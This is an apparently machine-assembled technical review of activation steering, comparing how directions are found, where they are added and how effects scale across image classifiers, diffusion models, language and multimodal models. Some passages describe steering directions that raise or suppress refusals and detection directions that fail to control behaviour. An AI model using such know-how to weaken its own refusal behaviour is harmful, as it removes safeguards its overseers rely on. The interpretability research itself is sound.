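# Does activation steering behave the same across vision, language and multimodal models?

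## What activation steering is and what is being compared

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs. The network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. In the simplest version, a researcher adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations to shift the output towards some concept or behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They recorded a language model's activations on the word "Love", subtracted its activations on "Hate", and added the difference while the model continued the words "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

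According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) and little extra computation. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a user can switch it off.

Researchers have steered image classifiers, image generators, language models, models that answer questions about images, and models that produce both images and text. They have mostly studied these kinds of models in separate literatures, so it is unclear how far a finding about one kind holds for another. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) points out this separation for text and images.

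### Activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers and passes the results on. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 lists of 768 numbers. In image models, the positions are usually patches, which are small squares of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, has 196 patches, each with its own activation at every layer.

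Most current language models and many image models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. When a researcher adds a vector to that total at a middle layer, the later layers process it along with everything else in the total.

The usual reason for expecting a fixed vector to have an intelligible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes as the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Activation space treats each list of numbers as a point, with one dimension for each entry. On this view, moving in one direction makes sentences more positive in sentiment, and moving in another makes the model more likely to refuse a request. A related idea, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents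 more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Two such directions overlap a little, so pushing an activation along one also moves it slightly along the other. Even if the linear representation hypothesis is right, then, there is no reason to expect steering to change only the intended concept.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

Write h for an activation and v for a direction of length one. The amount of the concept in h is its component along v, the dot product h·v, which one gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. Researchers mainly do one of three things with it:

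- Addition: h′ = h + αv. The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.
- Clamping: h′ = h + (c − h·v)v. Whatever the component was, it becomes c.
- Ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v. The component becomes zero, so this is clamping with c = 0.

A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose two inputs have activations (3, 1) and (0, 1). Their components along v are 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 and 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

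| Operation | (3, 1) becomes | Component along v | (0, 1) becomes | Component along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Add 2v | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | (1.2, 2.6) | 2.8 |
| Clamp to 5 | (4.44, 2.92) | 5 | (2.52, 4.36) | 5 |
| Ablate | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | (−0.48, 0.36) | 0 |

Addition shifts both inputs by the same amount and keeps the gap of 1.8 between them. Clamping removes the gap by shifting the first input by 2.4 and the second by 4.2. Suppose the behaviour of interest appears only when the component exceeds 4. Adding 2v then works on the first input and fails on the second, while clamping to 5 works on both but disturbs the second much more. Some apparent unreliability may therefore come from the choice of operation. None of the three operations changes the part of the activation at right angles to v, and the two inputs remain distinguishable there even after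 clamping.

Clamping is especially common with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes steering by setting the amount of one feature to a constant, higher to amplify the feature and lower to dampen it. The amount an SAE computes for a feature is never negative and need not equal the plain dot product above, so the same number c can mean different things in the two settings.

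The best-known case is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude in which researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its replies centred on the bridge. The feature was active on pictures of the bridge as well as mentions of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. This is an early sign that one direction can serve both text and images, but only as inputs, since the model produced only text.

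### A short history

The technique is older in vision than in language. By 2016 researchers had found directions in image generators that correspond to smiles. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions in an image classifier's activations that separate pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. It used the vectors to explain classifications rather than to change them. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) learned directions that zoom, shift or recolour a generated image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random list of numbers into a picture in a single pass. The paper changed that list rather than an activation inside the network, so its method is more a close relative of activation steering than an instance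 of it. Other groups soon found such directions without any labels, in work surveyed by *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020). In language, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make GPT-2 output one particular sentence, and recovered the sentences almost perfectly. Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a subtraction in 2023. The SAE work followed in 2024, when Anthropic (2024) described turning features up and down to check whether it had interpreted them correctly. Vision research has since drawn on language research too, with *SHIFT* (2026) treating steering in language models as a foundation for its own method of steering image diffusion models.

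### Five kinds of model

An image classifier takes a picture and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Steering a classifier means changing an inner activation and seeing which probabilities shift. Kim and colleagues measured only how fast the "zebra" logit would begin to change as the activation moved in the "striped" direction. Their score for a class is the share of its images for which that rate is positive. Because the rate is a slope at a single point, the score doesn't guarantee what would happen after a large step.

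*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes diffusion models as generating by reversing a gradual noising process. The network starts from noise and processes the whole picture many times, removing some of the noise at each step, so anyone who steers it has to choose denoising steps as well as layers. Scoring is also harder because the output is a picture rather than a label, and researchers need other tools to measure it. Jahanian and colleagues used several in their GAN experiments. To measure zoom, they used an object detector to draw a box around the main object and calculated the box's share of the image. For colour, they sampled 100 pixels per image. They compared images using LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look, and used FID, a distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, to see when the results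 stopped looking natural.

A language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A steered word therefore influences the words after it, separately from the vector's own effect on them. Turner and colleagues scored a "weddings" vector by counting completions that contained a wedding-related word. In GPT-2-XL, a larger GPT-2, the share of such completions rose from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. They scored toxicity and sentiment with automatic classifiers. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two possible answers and measured the logit of the answer showing the target behaviour minus the logit of the other.

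A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text. Steering can change the activations at the image patches, the text tokens, or both. The two sets of activations tend to lie in separate regions of activation space (the modality gap). Depending on the task, the score may be the share of questions about an image that the model answers correctly or, for a method such as the one in *Steering to Say No* (2026), whether the model refuses the requests it should and answers the rest.

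A unified multimodal model generates both text and images. Some models with this label have mostly separate weights for the two tasks, but Zeng and colleagues restricted themselves to three, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, that produce text tokens and image tokens in one stream from shared weights. These three are also useful for the comparison because they generate images token by token, as they do text. Elsewhere, models usually generate text token by token and images by denoising, so a difference between a language model and a diffusion model could be due to the modality or to the method of generation.

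### Why the scores do not line up

It would be convenient to put all these results on one axis and see where steering works best. The measures do not allow it.

| Measure | Scale | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Class or answer probability | 0 to 1 | Changes near either end, where it flattens |
| Share of images with a positive slope (Kim and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | The size of the effect |
| Logit difference (Tan and colleagues) | No limit in either direction | Anything outside the two answers |
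| Judge's concept rate (Zeng and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | Any increase after the judge already notices the change |
| Perceptual distance between images (LPIPS) | From 0 upwards | Whether the change was the intended one |
| Distance from real images (FID) | From 0 upwards, lower is better | Whether the concept is present at all |

The same effect in the same model can look different on two of these scales. Suppose that each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the logit difference between two answers, starting from zero. On the logit scale, the response is a straight line. But the probability of the first answer rises from 50% to 88%, then 98%, then 99.8%, so the first unit adds 38 percentage points and the third adds less than two. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that the vector was losing its effect. Tan and colleagues chose the logit difference partly for this reason,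 expecting it to follow the activations more linearly.

Zeng and colleagues use another AI model as the judge. It sees a steered and an unsteered output in random order and picks the one that shows more of a concept, such as happiness. The concept rate is the share of 20 prompts on which it picks correctly. A rate of 0.9 means that the judge picked correctly on 18 of the 20 prompts, whereas a class probability of 0.9 describes a classifier's output for one picture. A faint smile counts as much as an enormous grin, provided the judge notices it. The judge's agreement with human raters was decent but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

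Like scores, steering strengths can't be compared across papers, because a value such as α = 1 is a different intervention in each. Tan and colleagues multiplied their vectors by numbers between −1.5 and 1.5, where 1 means the full average difference between the two sets of examples. Zeng and colleagues first scaled every vector to length one. Jahanian and colleagues measured the strength of a shift in pixels.

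Steering can be compared across model types by the shape of a response and by its size relative to something else in the same model. Zeng and colleagues measure relative size by dividing the effect of a vector from the other modality by the effect of a vector from the same modality, using the same judge for both. This ratio can be high even when the transferred vector has little effect, because the same-modality vector may be weak too.

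### Three questions for the evidence

One comparison is whether the effect grows in the same way as the steering strength α rises. Every study that varies α produces a curve, and these curves can differ in where they start to climb, whether they level off, and how far α can rise before the output breaks down (the usable range). Because of the logit problem above, a difference in curvature between a classifier and a text generator means little unless it also appears under a different measure, so a collapse of the output is better evidence.

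Another question is whether steering has similar side effects across models. Text can become repetitive or ungrammatical, and a picture can lose its subject or stop looking like a photograph. The scores for text fluency and image realism measure different things, as do the scores for the steered concept in text and in images. A vector may also introduce a second concept without reducing quality, so not every side effect is a loss of quality.

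Averages are a poor guide to whether steering's reliability carries over between modalities. Tan and colleagues scored each input separately, by the slope of its logit difference against steering strength, and on several of their datasets almost half of the inputs moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. A strict test across modalities would use the same concepts in one model to steer both text and images, then check whether the concepts that behave consistently in text also do so in images. The experiments of Zeng and colleagues come closest to that design. However, their judge gives only a 1 or a 0, and the 0 covers both ties and outputs that moved the wrong way, so a low concept rate could mean that a vector does nothing or that it often has the opposite effect.

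## How a direction is found and where in the model it is added

Most steering directions come from one of four methods: subtracting average activations, training a linear classifier, picking a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or searching for directions without labels. Work on language models relies mostly on subtraction and SAE features. Linear classifiers have a longer history in image classification, and researchers have tried all four methods on diffusion models.

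### Subtracting averages, and the trouble with pictures

A difference of means needs one set of inputs with the concept and one without it. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activation at a chosen layer and position for each input, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts one average from the other. According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026), this method is the usual choice for language models because it works well.

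A direction isolates a concept best when the inputs come in matched pairs. *SHIFT*, which steers the image diffusion model Flux.1, uses pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". If each activation is the sum of a part due to the elephant and a part due to any added style, subtracting the first prompt's activation from the second's removes the elephant part and leaves the style part. If the two sets of prompts contained different animals, the animal parts would cancel only on average, and only if neither set had more elephants than the other. A few matched pairs can be enough, and *SHIFT* uses 20 for an object such as the cartoon dog Snoopy or for a painter's style.

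Matched pictures are harder to make than matched sentences. A writer can add four words to a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. In a picture, moving a dog's leg also changes its shadow and uncovers some background. An image generator prompted for the same scene with one change often changes other things.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, ran into this problem when they built a set of test images for SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL. For each of nine kinds of edit, they took 50 pairs of prompts and generated both pictures from the same random noise, which is the closest equivalent in a diffusion model to keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. They kept a pair only if both pictures showed what they should and an automatic segmentation tool had outlined the right regions, which left 296 of the 450 pairs. Of the 50 pairs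 for each kind of edit, 47 passed for style but only 20 for pose. Some of the failures may have come from the segmentation tool rather than the generator.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) got around this problem in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* when they looked for features of an image encoder that respond to writing in a picture. They pasted a word onto each photograph in a standard set, which gave them exact pairs with and without the word. Hair colour can't be changed that simply, so they compared photographs of blond celebrities with photographs of other celebrities. Hair colour correlates with gender in that collection, so the difference between the two groups can also reflect gender. *SHIFT* pairs prompts instead of finished pictures, uses the same random seed for both, and records activations at the text tokens.

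### Training a classifier

Kim and colleagues found their concept activation vectors with a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "stripes" if the total is high enough. The list of weights is a direction in activation space, and moving an activation in that direction raises the total faster than moving it in any other.

A linear classifier and the difference of means can give quite different directions from the same examples. Suppose the concept raises each of two coordinates by 1 on average, and that for other reasons the first varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means is (1, 1). If both groups are normally distributed with these spreads and the coordinates vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each coordinate by the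 difference divided by the variance, which gives (1/1, 1/0.01) = (1, 100). This direction is about 44 degrees away from the difference of means and gives the first coordinate almost no weight. That is sensible for classification, since the second coordinate is the more reliable sign of the concept, but the direction could be useless for steering because the later layers might respond only to the first coordinate.

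*SHIFT* directly compares classifier directions with differences of means, in a variant of the method that adds vectors to the output of the attention step. The test was to remove Snoopy from generated pictures. Success was measured by a CLIP score, a neural network's estimate of how well a picture matches its prompt, which should fall when Snoopy disappears. The score started at 28.3 and fell to 23.9 with classifier directions and 22.8 with a difference of means averaged over all the text tokens. Using a separate difference of means for each token position lowered it to 15.9, but also disturbed pictures of other characters more. In this case, averaging over positions mattered more than the choice between a classifier and a difference of means.

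### Directions without labels

Training an SAE requires no labelled examples, but it does require a great many activations. Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million prompts and collected activations at each cell of a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million for each part of the network they studied. Each of their final SAEs had 5,120 features. After training, someone still has to find out which feature, if any, corresponds to the concept they want.

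Surkov and colleagues mention two other label-free methods for diffusion models, both from 2024, that search for the directions themselves. Both use self-supervision, where the training signal comes from the data rather than from human labels. One of them, NoiseCLR, uses contrastive learning, which pulls some examples together and pushes others apart during training. A person also has to look at the results of these methods to see what each direction does. Transport-based methods fit a map from one set of activations to the other instead of using a single fixed vector.

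### SAE features in CLIP's image encoder

Joseph and colleagues ran the most systematic test of steering in an image encoder, using CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption end up with similar output vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors for a list of candidate labels and picks the closest. The labels can be chosen after training, and Joseph and colleagues used 5,000 words.

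Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on each layer of the image encoder, with 49,152 features for activations of 768 numbers. To test a feature, they clamped it to a fixed value at every patch of a picture and recorded the change in the probabilities of the 5,000 words. The feature's steerability score is the squared change, averaged over pictures and summed over the words. Suppose a feature moves all the probability evenly onto n words that had almost none before. Each word gains 1/n, so the score is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, which is 1 for a single word and 0.5 for two. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which in this idealised case means it concentrates the probability on fewer than ten words.

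Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 features of the last layer at a clamping value of 150, since higher values changed nothing further. Of these, 1,322 passed the threshold, and about 100 put all the probability on one concept, such as "dragon". Another feature, labelled "apache", spread the probability over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". The features that failed either did very little or scattered the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. They suggest that such a feature may have no effect on the output, may need other features alongside it, or may represent something outside the 5,000 words.

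The score is an imperfect measure of good steering. A feature scores best when it makes CLIP output "dragon" for every picture, even though the output then reflects nothing else in the picture. The score also doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two kinds of tree.

Joseph and colleagues also steered single neurons, which here are the individual entries of the activation. The SAE features reached about 11% of the vocabulary (some 550 words) and the neurons about 1% (some 50). However, they sampled a quarter of each kind, which is about 12,000 features and only 192 neurons, so the neurons reached more words per direction tested. The share that counted as steerable was similar for both, at roughly 10–15%. The SAE's advantage is that it offers far more directions to choose from, which helps someone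 looking for a particular concept. The 550 may also be slightly too high, because the published formula for coverage counts features that pass a stricter threshold rather than distinct words, so two features for the same word would count twice.

The study also found 300 to 700 active SAE features at each image patch, with more at the centre of the picture than at the edges. SAEs trained on GPT-2 had about 20 to 50 per token, and Joseph and colleagues put the difference at 3 to 14 times. If a patch is a mixture of several hundred features, changing one of them might alter a smaller part of the whole than it would in a sentence. However, some of the gap could come from training settings, because the number of active features depends on how heavily training penalises them, and the GPT-2 SAEs came from a different project with its own settings.

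Ablation had more practical results. CLIP may classify a photograph of something else as a tiger if the word "tiger" is pasted on it. Joseph and colleagues ablated 495 features that were more active on pictures with pasted words. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. The gains were smaller where they had only unmatched groups of pictures instead of matched pairs. Ablating features for blond hair raised the accuracy of gender classification from 77.8% to 81.1% in the group of celebrities it classified least accurately. Ablating features for land and water backgrounds raised a bird classifier's accuracy on its worst group from 22.4% to 24.6%. The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger gains to the matched pairs.

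### The dispute over SAE steering in language models

Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are worth using to steer language models. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, gives a model an ordinary instruction while steering it towards a concept. Another language model, GPT-4o, rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues found that SAE features did worse than simple baselines, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

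Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the labels were largely at fault. AxBench had taken its feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen made their own from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. A feature that is active on posts tagged "baseball" and seldom on others gets the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and clamped each feature on every token in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They chose the strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. For several forums, the scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but remained below the scores for prompting.

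The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, with its original concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which they suggest are simpler for the model, so LoRA might have improved too. The ratings for including the concept are better evidence, because the features and the prompts were tested on the same labels and the gap between them mostly closed. So SAEs do contain good steering directions for some concepts, but a well-matched feature may not exist for the particular concept someone needs.

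These results don't show that SAE steering works better in vision than in language, because the tests differed. In the CLIP study, a feature could pass by leading to any of 5,000 words, without anyone predicting which one. AxBench names the concept in advance and penalises damage to the rest of the reply. The CLIP study also compared its features only with neurons, not with difference of means. Surkov and colleagues included a simple baseline in their SDXL Turbo experiments. They added the activations from the region of interest in one picture to the other picture and subtracted the ones they replaced. SAE features did better in eight of the nine kinds of edit, though Surkov and colleagues call the baseline "highly effective".

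### Why a direction that detects a concept may not control it

Subtraction, classifiers and labelled SAE features all rely on the assumption that a direction that distinguishes inputs with a concept from inputs without it will also produce the concept when added. Several language-model studies from 2026 show that this assumption can fail.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones (for example, the capital of "Norlandia"). From the fifth layer on, both a classifier and a difference of means could perfectly separate the two kinds of question using the activations. But adding the difference of means, which should have made the model treat a place as invented, led to fewer refusals and more made-up answers. An SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying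 it up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

The direction that did cause refusals came from the model's output weights. Galeone and colleagues averaged the weights for words that begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". A detection direction built in the same way was nearly perpendicular to it, at 83 degrees, as was the difference of means, at about 93 degrees. Their explanation is that something else dominates the output. In the last layer, the model gave about 99% probability to repeating the beginning of the invented name, "Nor", and the part of the activation perpendicular to the detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it.

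One direction can both detect a behavior and control it. The same model always put its JSON (a structured data format) inside code fences, the marks that set code apart from text. A single direction from the output weights distinguished fenced from unfenced output and, when added, removed the fences every time. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction does not predict whether steering will work, because a difference of means for code fences is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that removes them. Many different directions can detect the same thing, and one has to steer with each to find out what it does.

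Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction partly fixed the problem. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one false alarm among 55 real questions.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a more complete failure. They steered seven language models along directions for hallucination at six strengths, without correcting a single wrong answer to a trivia question. But their task was harder than getting a model to refuse questions it can't answer, because no vector can supply a fact the model never learned. They also added the vector at only one layer and one position, and their detectors were mediocre, scoring between 0.58 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their result is a reason for caution about using such directions to correct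 facts, but weaker evidence about detection and control in general.

Torop and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. They found vectors that detect a concept well but reliably suppress it when added. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector was very good at detecting wealth-seeking answers (0.97 on the same scale), yet the model chose fewer such answers as more of the vector was added. This differs from the unreliability that Tan and colleagues measured, where a vector works on most inputs but backfires on some. Here the average effect is reversed, so one can flip the vector's sign.

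Torop and colleagues also found a way to tell which vectors to flip without generating any text. They add the vector in one head and check whether later heads that detect the concept respond more or less strongly to it. This classified 81% of 90 test vectors correctly. When they used it to choose the signs in an existing method that steers many heads at once, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. It is less clear how common reversed vectors are, because the 45 in the test set were the strongest found in a search of three models and five concepts.

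All of this evidence comes from language models. The closest result in vision is that the large majority of CLIP features failed the steerability test, but some may have failed only because the vocabulary lacked the right word.

### The best layer to read is not the best layer to steer

Researchers often make a similar assumption when choosing the layer. They train a classifier at every layer and add the vector where the classifier is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* on three omni-modal models, which take text, audio and images as input. All the steered output was text.

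They collected 375 examples, 25 for each combination of five emotions and three modalities, and measured how well a classifier trained on audio or images recognised the emotion in text. They then computed a steering vector at each layer as a difference of means, after removing the two directions in which the whole dataset varied most. They scaled the vector to 12% of the activation's length before adding it. They scored steering by the change in the target emotion's probability according to a separate text classifier.

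| Where Wang and colleagues added the joy vector in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in probability of joy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, where reading is best | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 |
| Layer 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to +0.31 |
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 |

Wang and colleagues report that steering has about 26 times more effect at the best place to steer than at the best place to read, but that figure compares four layers with one. The ratio between layer 18 and layer 27 is about 7, and this is also uncertain because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero and from that of a random vector. A larger sweep over all 28 layers supports the basic finding. Steering did almost nothing in the first six layers and the last three, and the best single layers were 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

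The failure at layer 27 makes sense because it is the last layer, so a vector added there has no later layers to act through. Wang and colleagues also checked at which layer the model's next word becomes fixed, by converting each layer's activation directly into word probabilities. The word for the emotion entered the top 50 candidates at about layer 23. They conclude that steering works best after the emotion is clearly represented but before the next word is fixed.

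Reading accuracy is still a partial guide to where to steer. By layer 20 the classifier had reached 95% of its best accuracy, so the best layers for steering were also good layers for reading. Across layers, the correlation between reading accuracy and steering effect ranged from 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers between the two peaks would count as evidence of a separation between reading and steering. The results met only the gap criterion.

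| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network in all three models, and Wang and colleagues call this band an architectural invariant. I would not rely much on that claim, because the band covers a quarter of the network and there are only three models. In MiniCPM-o, steering at four layers had almost no effect (+0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero), so it matters little which layer was best in that model.

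The effect of steering varied somewhat with the modality of the input. Adding the joy vector at the same four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni raised the probability of joy by 0.55 after a text prompt, 0.67 after speech and 0.33 after an image. The best layer may also depend on the type of concept.

### Tokens, patches and denoising steps

Besides a layer, the researcher has to choose positions. The options depend on the kind of model.

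| Study | Kind of model | Positions | Layers or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Language | Last token of the prompt | One |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Language | Every token | One |
| Wang and colleagues | Omni-modal, text output | End of the prompt and every generated token | One or four |
| Joseph and colleagues | Image encoder | Every patch | One |
| *SHIFT* | Diffusion | Text tokens, at every denoising step | 19 |
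| Surkov and colleagues | Diffusion | Chosen parts of the image, at some or all denoising steps | Up to four |

In a language model, a vector added only at the last prompt token can influence later words only through that position, whereas one added at every generated token acts directly throughout the reply. In the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT, researchers have steered the image tokens in the early layers.

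For diffusion models, *SHIFT* computes its vectors at the first denoising step only and reuses them at all the others, which worked about as well as using a new vector at each step. On the full version of Flux.1, which takes 28 steps, recording activations takes 0.57 seconds per prompt for the first step, compared with 13.3 seconds for all 28. Vectors from a faster, four-step version of the model worked on the full version almost as well as its own. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 605 instances of nudity without steering, 152 with the full version's own vectors and 156 with those from the four-step version.

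This may be partly because the method steers only the text tokens, which matter most at the start. In an analysis that *SHIFT* cites, text features accounted for 89.9% of the measured influence on the output at the first step of the four-step model and 5.4% at the last. If so, a vector that is slightly out of date by the later steps can do little harm. The result might not hold for vectors added to image positions.

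The point within a layer where the direction is added also matters. A block of Flux.1 takes in an activation X and adds an update R, so its output is X + R. Suppose the prompt without the concept gives X₁ and R₁, and the prompt with it gives X₂ and R₂. Changing only the update from R₁ to R₂ produces X₁ + R₂, which still contains the old X₁. Adding the full difference between the two block outputs to X₁ + R₁ gives X₂ + R₂, the intended activation. Steering the attention output removed Snoopy about as well as steering the block output, but it changed pictures of other characters more.

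Surkov and colleagues steer the image side instead. They add an SAE feature only in the parts of the picture that the user has painted over, a form of spatial control with no real equivalent in text. They trained their SAEs on SDXL Turbo generating pictures in a single step, but the features also worked when it took four steps, and in the original Stable Diffusion XL, which takes about 20. The slower model needed one adjustment because at each step it processes the picture once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the results. A feature added to both passes largely cancels out, so they add it to the pass with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

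The block where they added a feature made more difference than the denoising step. One block near the end was the most useful for changing colour, material, background and style. The block before it was the most useful for adding, removing or altering objects, and a block in the middle had little effect on anything. The same vector can be used at many denoising steps, whereas *SHIFT* and Wang and colleagues both compute a separate vector for each layer they steer. Denoising steps therefore seem to behave more like the successive tokens of a reply than like layers.

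## How the effect grows with steering strength

After choosing a direction, a layer and a set of positions, a researcher still has to choose the steering strength α. Papers often call the response to α linear, but "linear" can mean three different things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of "linear"

In the weakest sense, a linear effect means that some internal score rises in proportion to the steering strength α. This holds by construction for the activation's component along the steering vector v, since adding αv raises that component by exactly α at that layer if v has length one. Scores that the model computes later, such as the logits, need not rise in proportion to α, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

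In a stronger sense, a linear effect means that the visible behaviour rises in proportion to α. This usually fails even when the internal score rises linearly with α, because the model converts the score nonlinearly into a probability. The usual score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a behaviour with probability p. For a choice between two answers, it equals the difference between their logits. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and rise by 1 for each unit of α.

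| α | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.95 |

The log-odds rise by 2 at every step, but the probability rises by 22 percentage points, then 46, then 22. The next step, to α = 8, would add only 4. If the model always gives the likelier of two answers, its answer changes only once, at α = 3, where the log-odds cross zero.

The third meaning is that the effects of two vectors add up. This too can be true of the log-odds but not of the probabilities, so two vectors that don't interact can look as if they do. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and each vector adds 2. Either vector alone raises the probability by 22 points, but both together raise it by 68, which looks like cooperation. If each vector adds 4 instead, either one alone raises the probability by 68 points and both together raise it by 95, which looks like redundancy.

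Real vectors can also strengthen each other's concepts, because directions in a crowded activation space overlap. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.2, adding 5 units of each raises the component along each by 6, with 5 units coming from its own vector and 1 from the other.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, 2026) use this overlap to explain why inputs respond differently. For any one input, an ideal direction leads from its activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A fixed vector deviates slightly from that direction, and the deviation can help or hinder expression of the concept, depending on which other concepts the deviation contains. They argue that the difference between the two activations is not enough to predict whether it will help or hinder. If they are right, different inputs begin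 to respond at different values of α, and a curve averaged over many inputs is smoother than the curve for any one of them.

### A theory for language models

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the curve for a simplified language model. The vocabulary is divided into one group of tokens per concept, and each context contains tokens from a single group. One matrix converts the activation directly into logits, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that real text isn't divided into concepts this way, but the simplification isolates the effect of the steering strength, α.

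They steer with a difference of means. For each token z, let M(z) be the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the contexts without it. Adding αv then adds αM(z) to the token's logit, apart from a constant that is the same for every token. It follows that

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every token's logit moves in a straight line, but the tokens compete for a fixed total of probability. A made-up vocabulary of three words shows what happens. The target concept is joy.

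| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1% | 6% | 60% | 94% |
| happy | 1 | 9% | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| table | 0 | 90% | 74% | 13% | under 1% |

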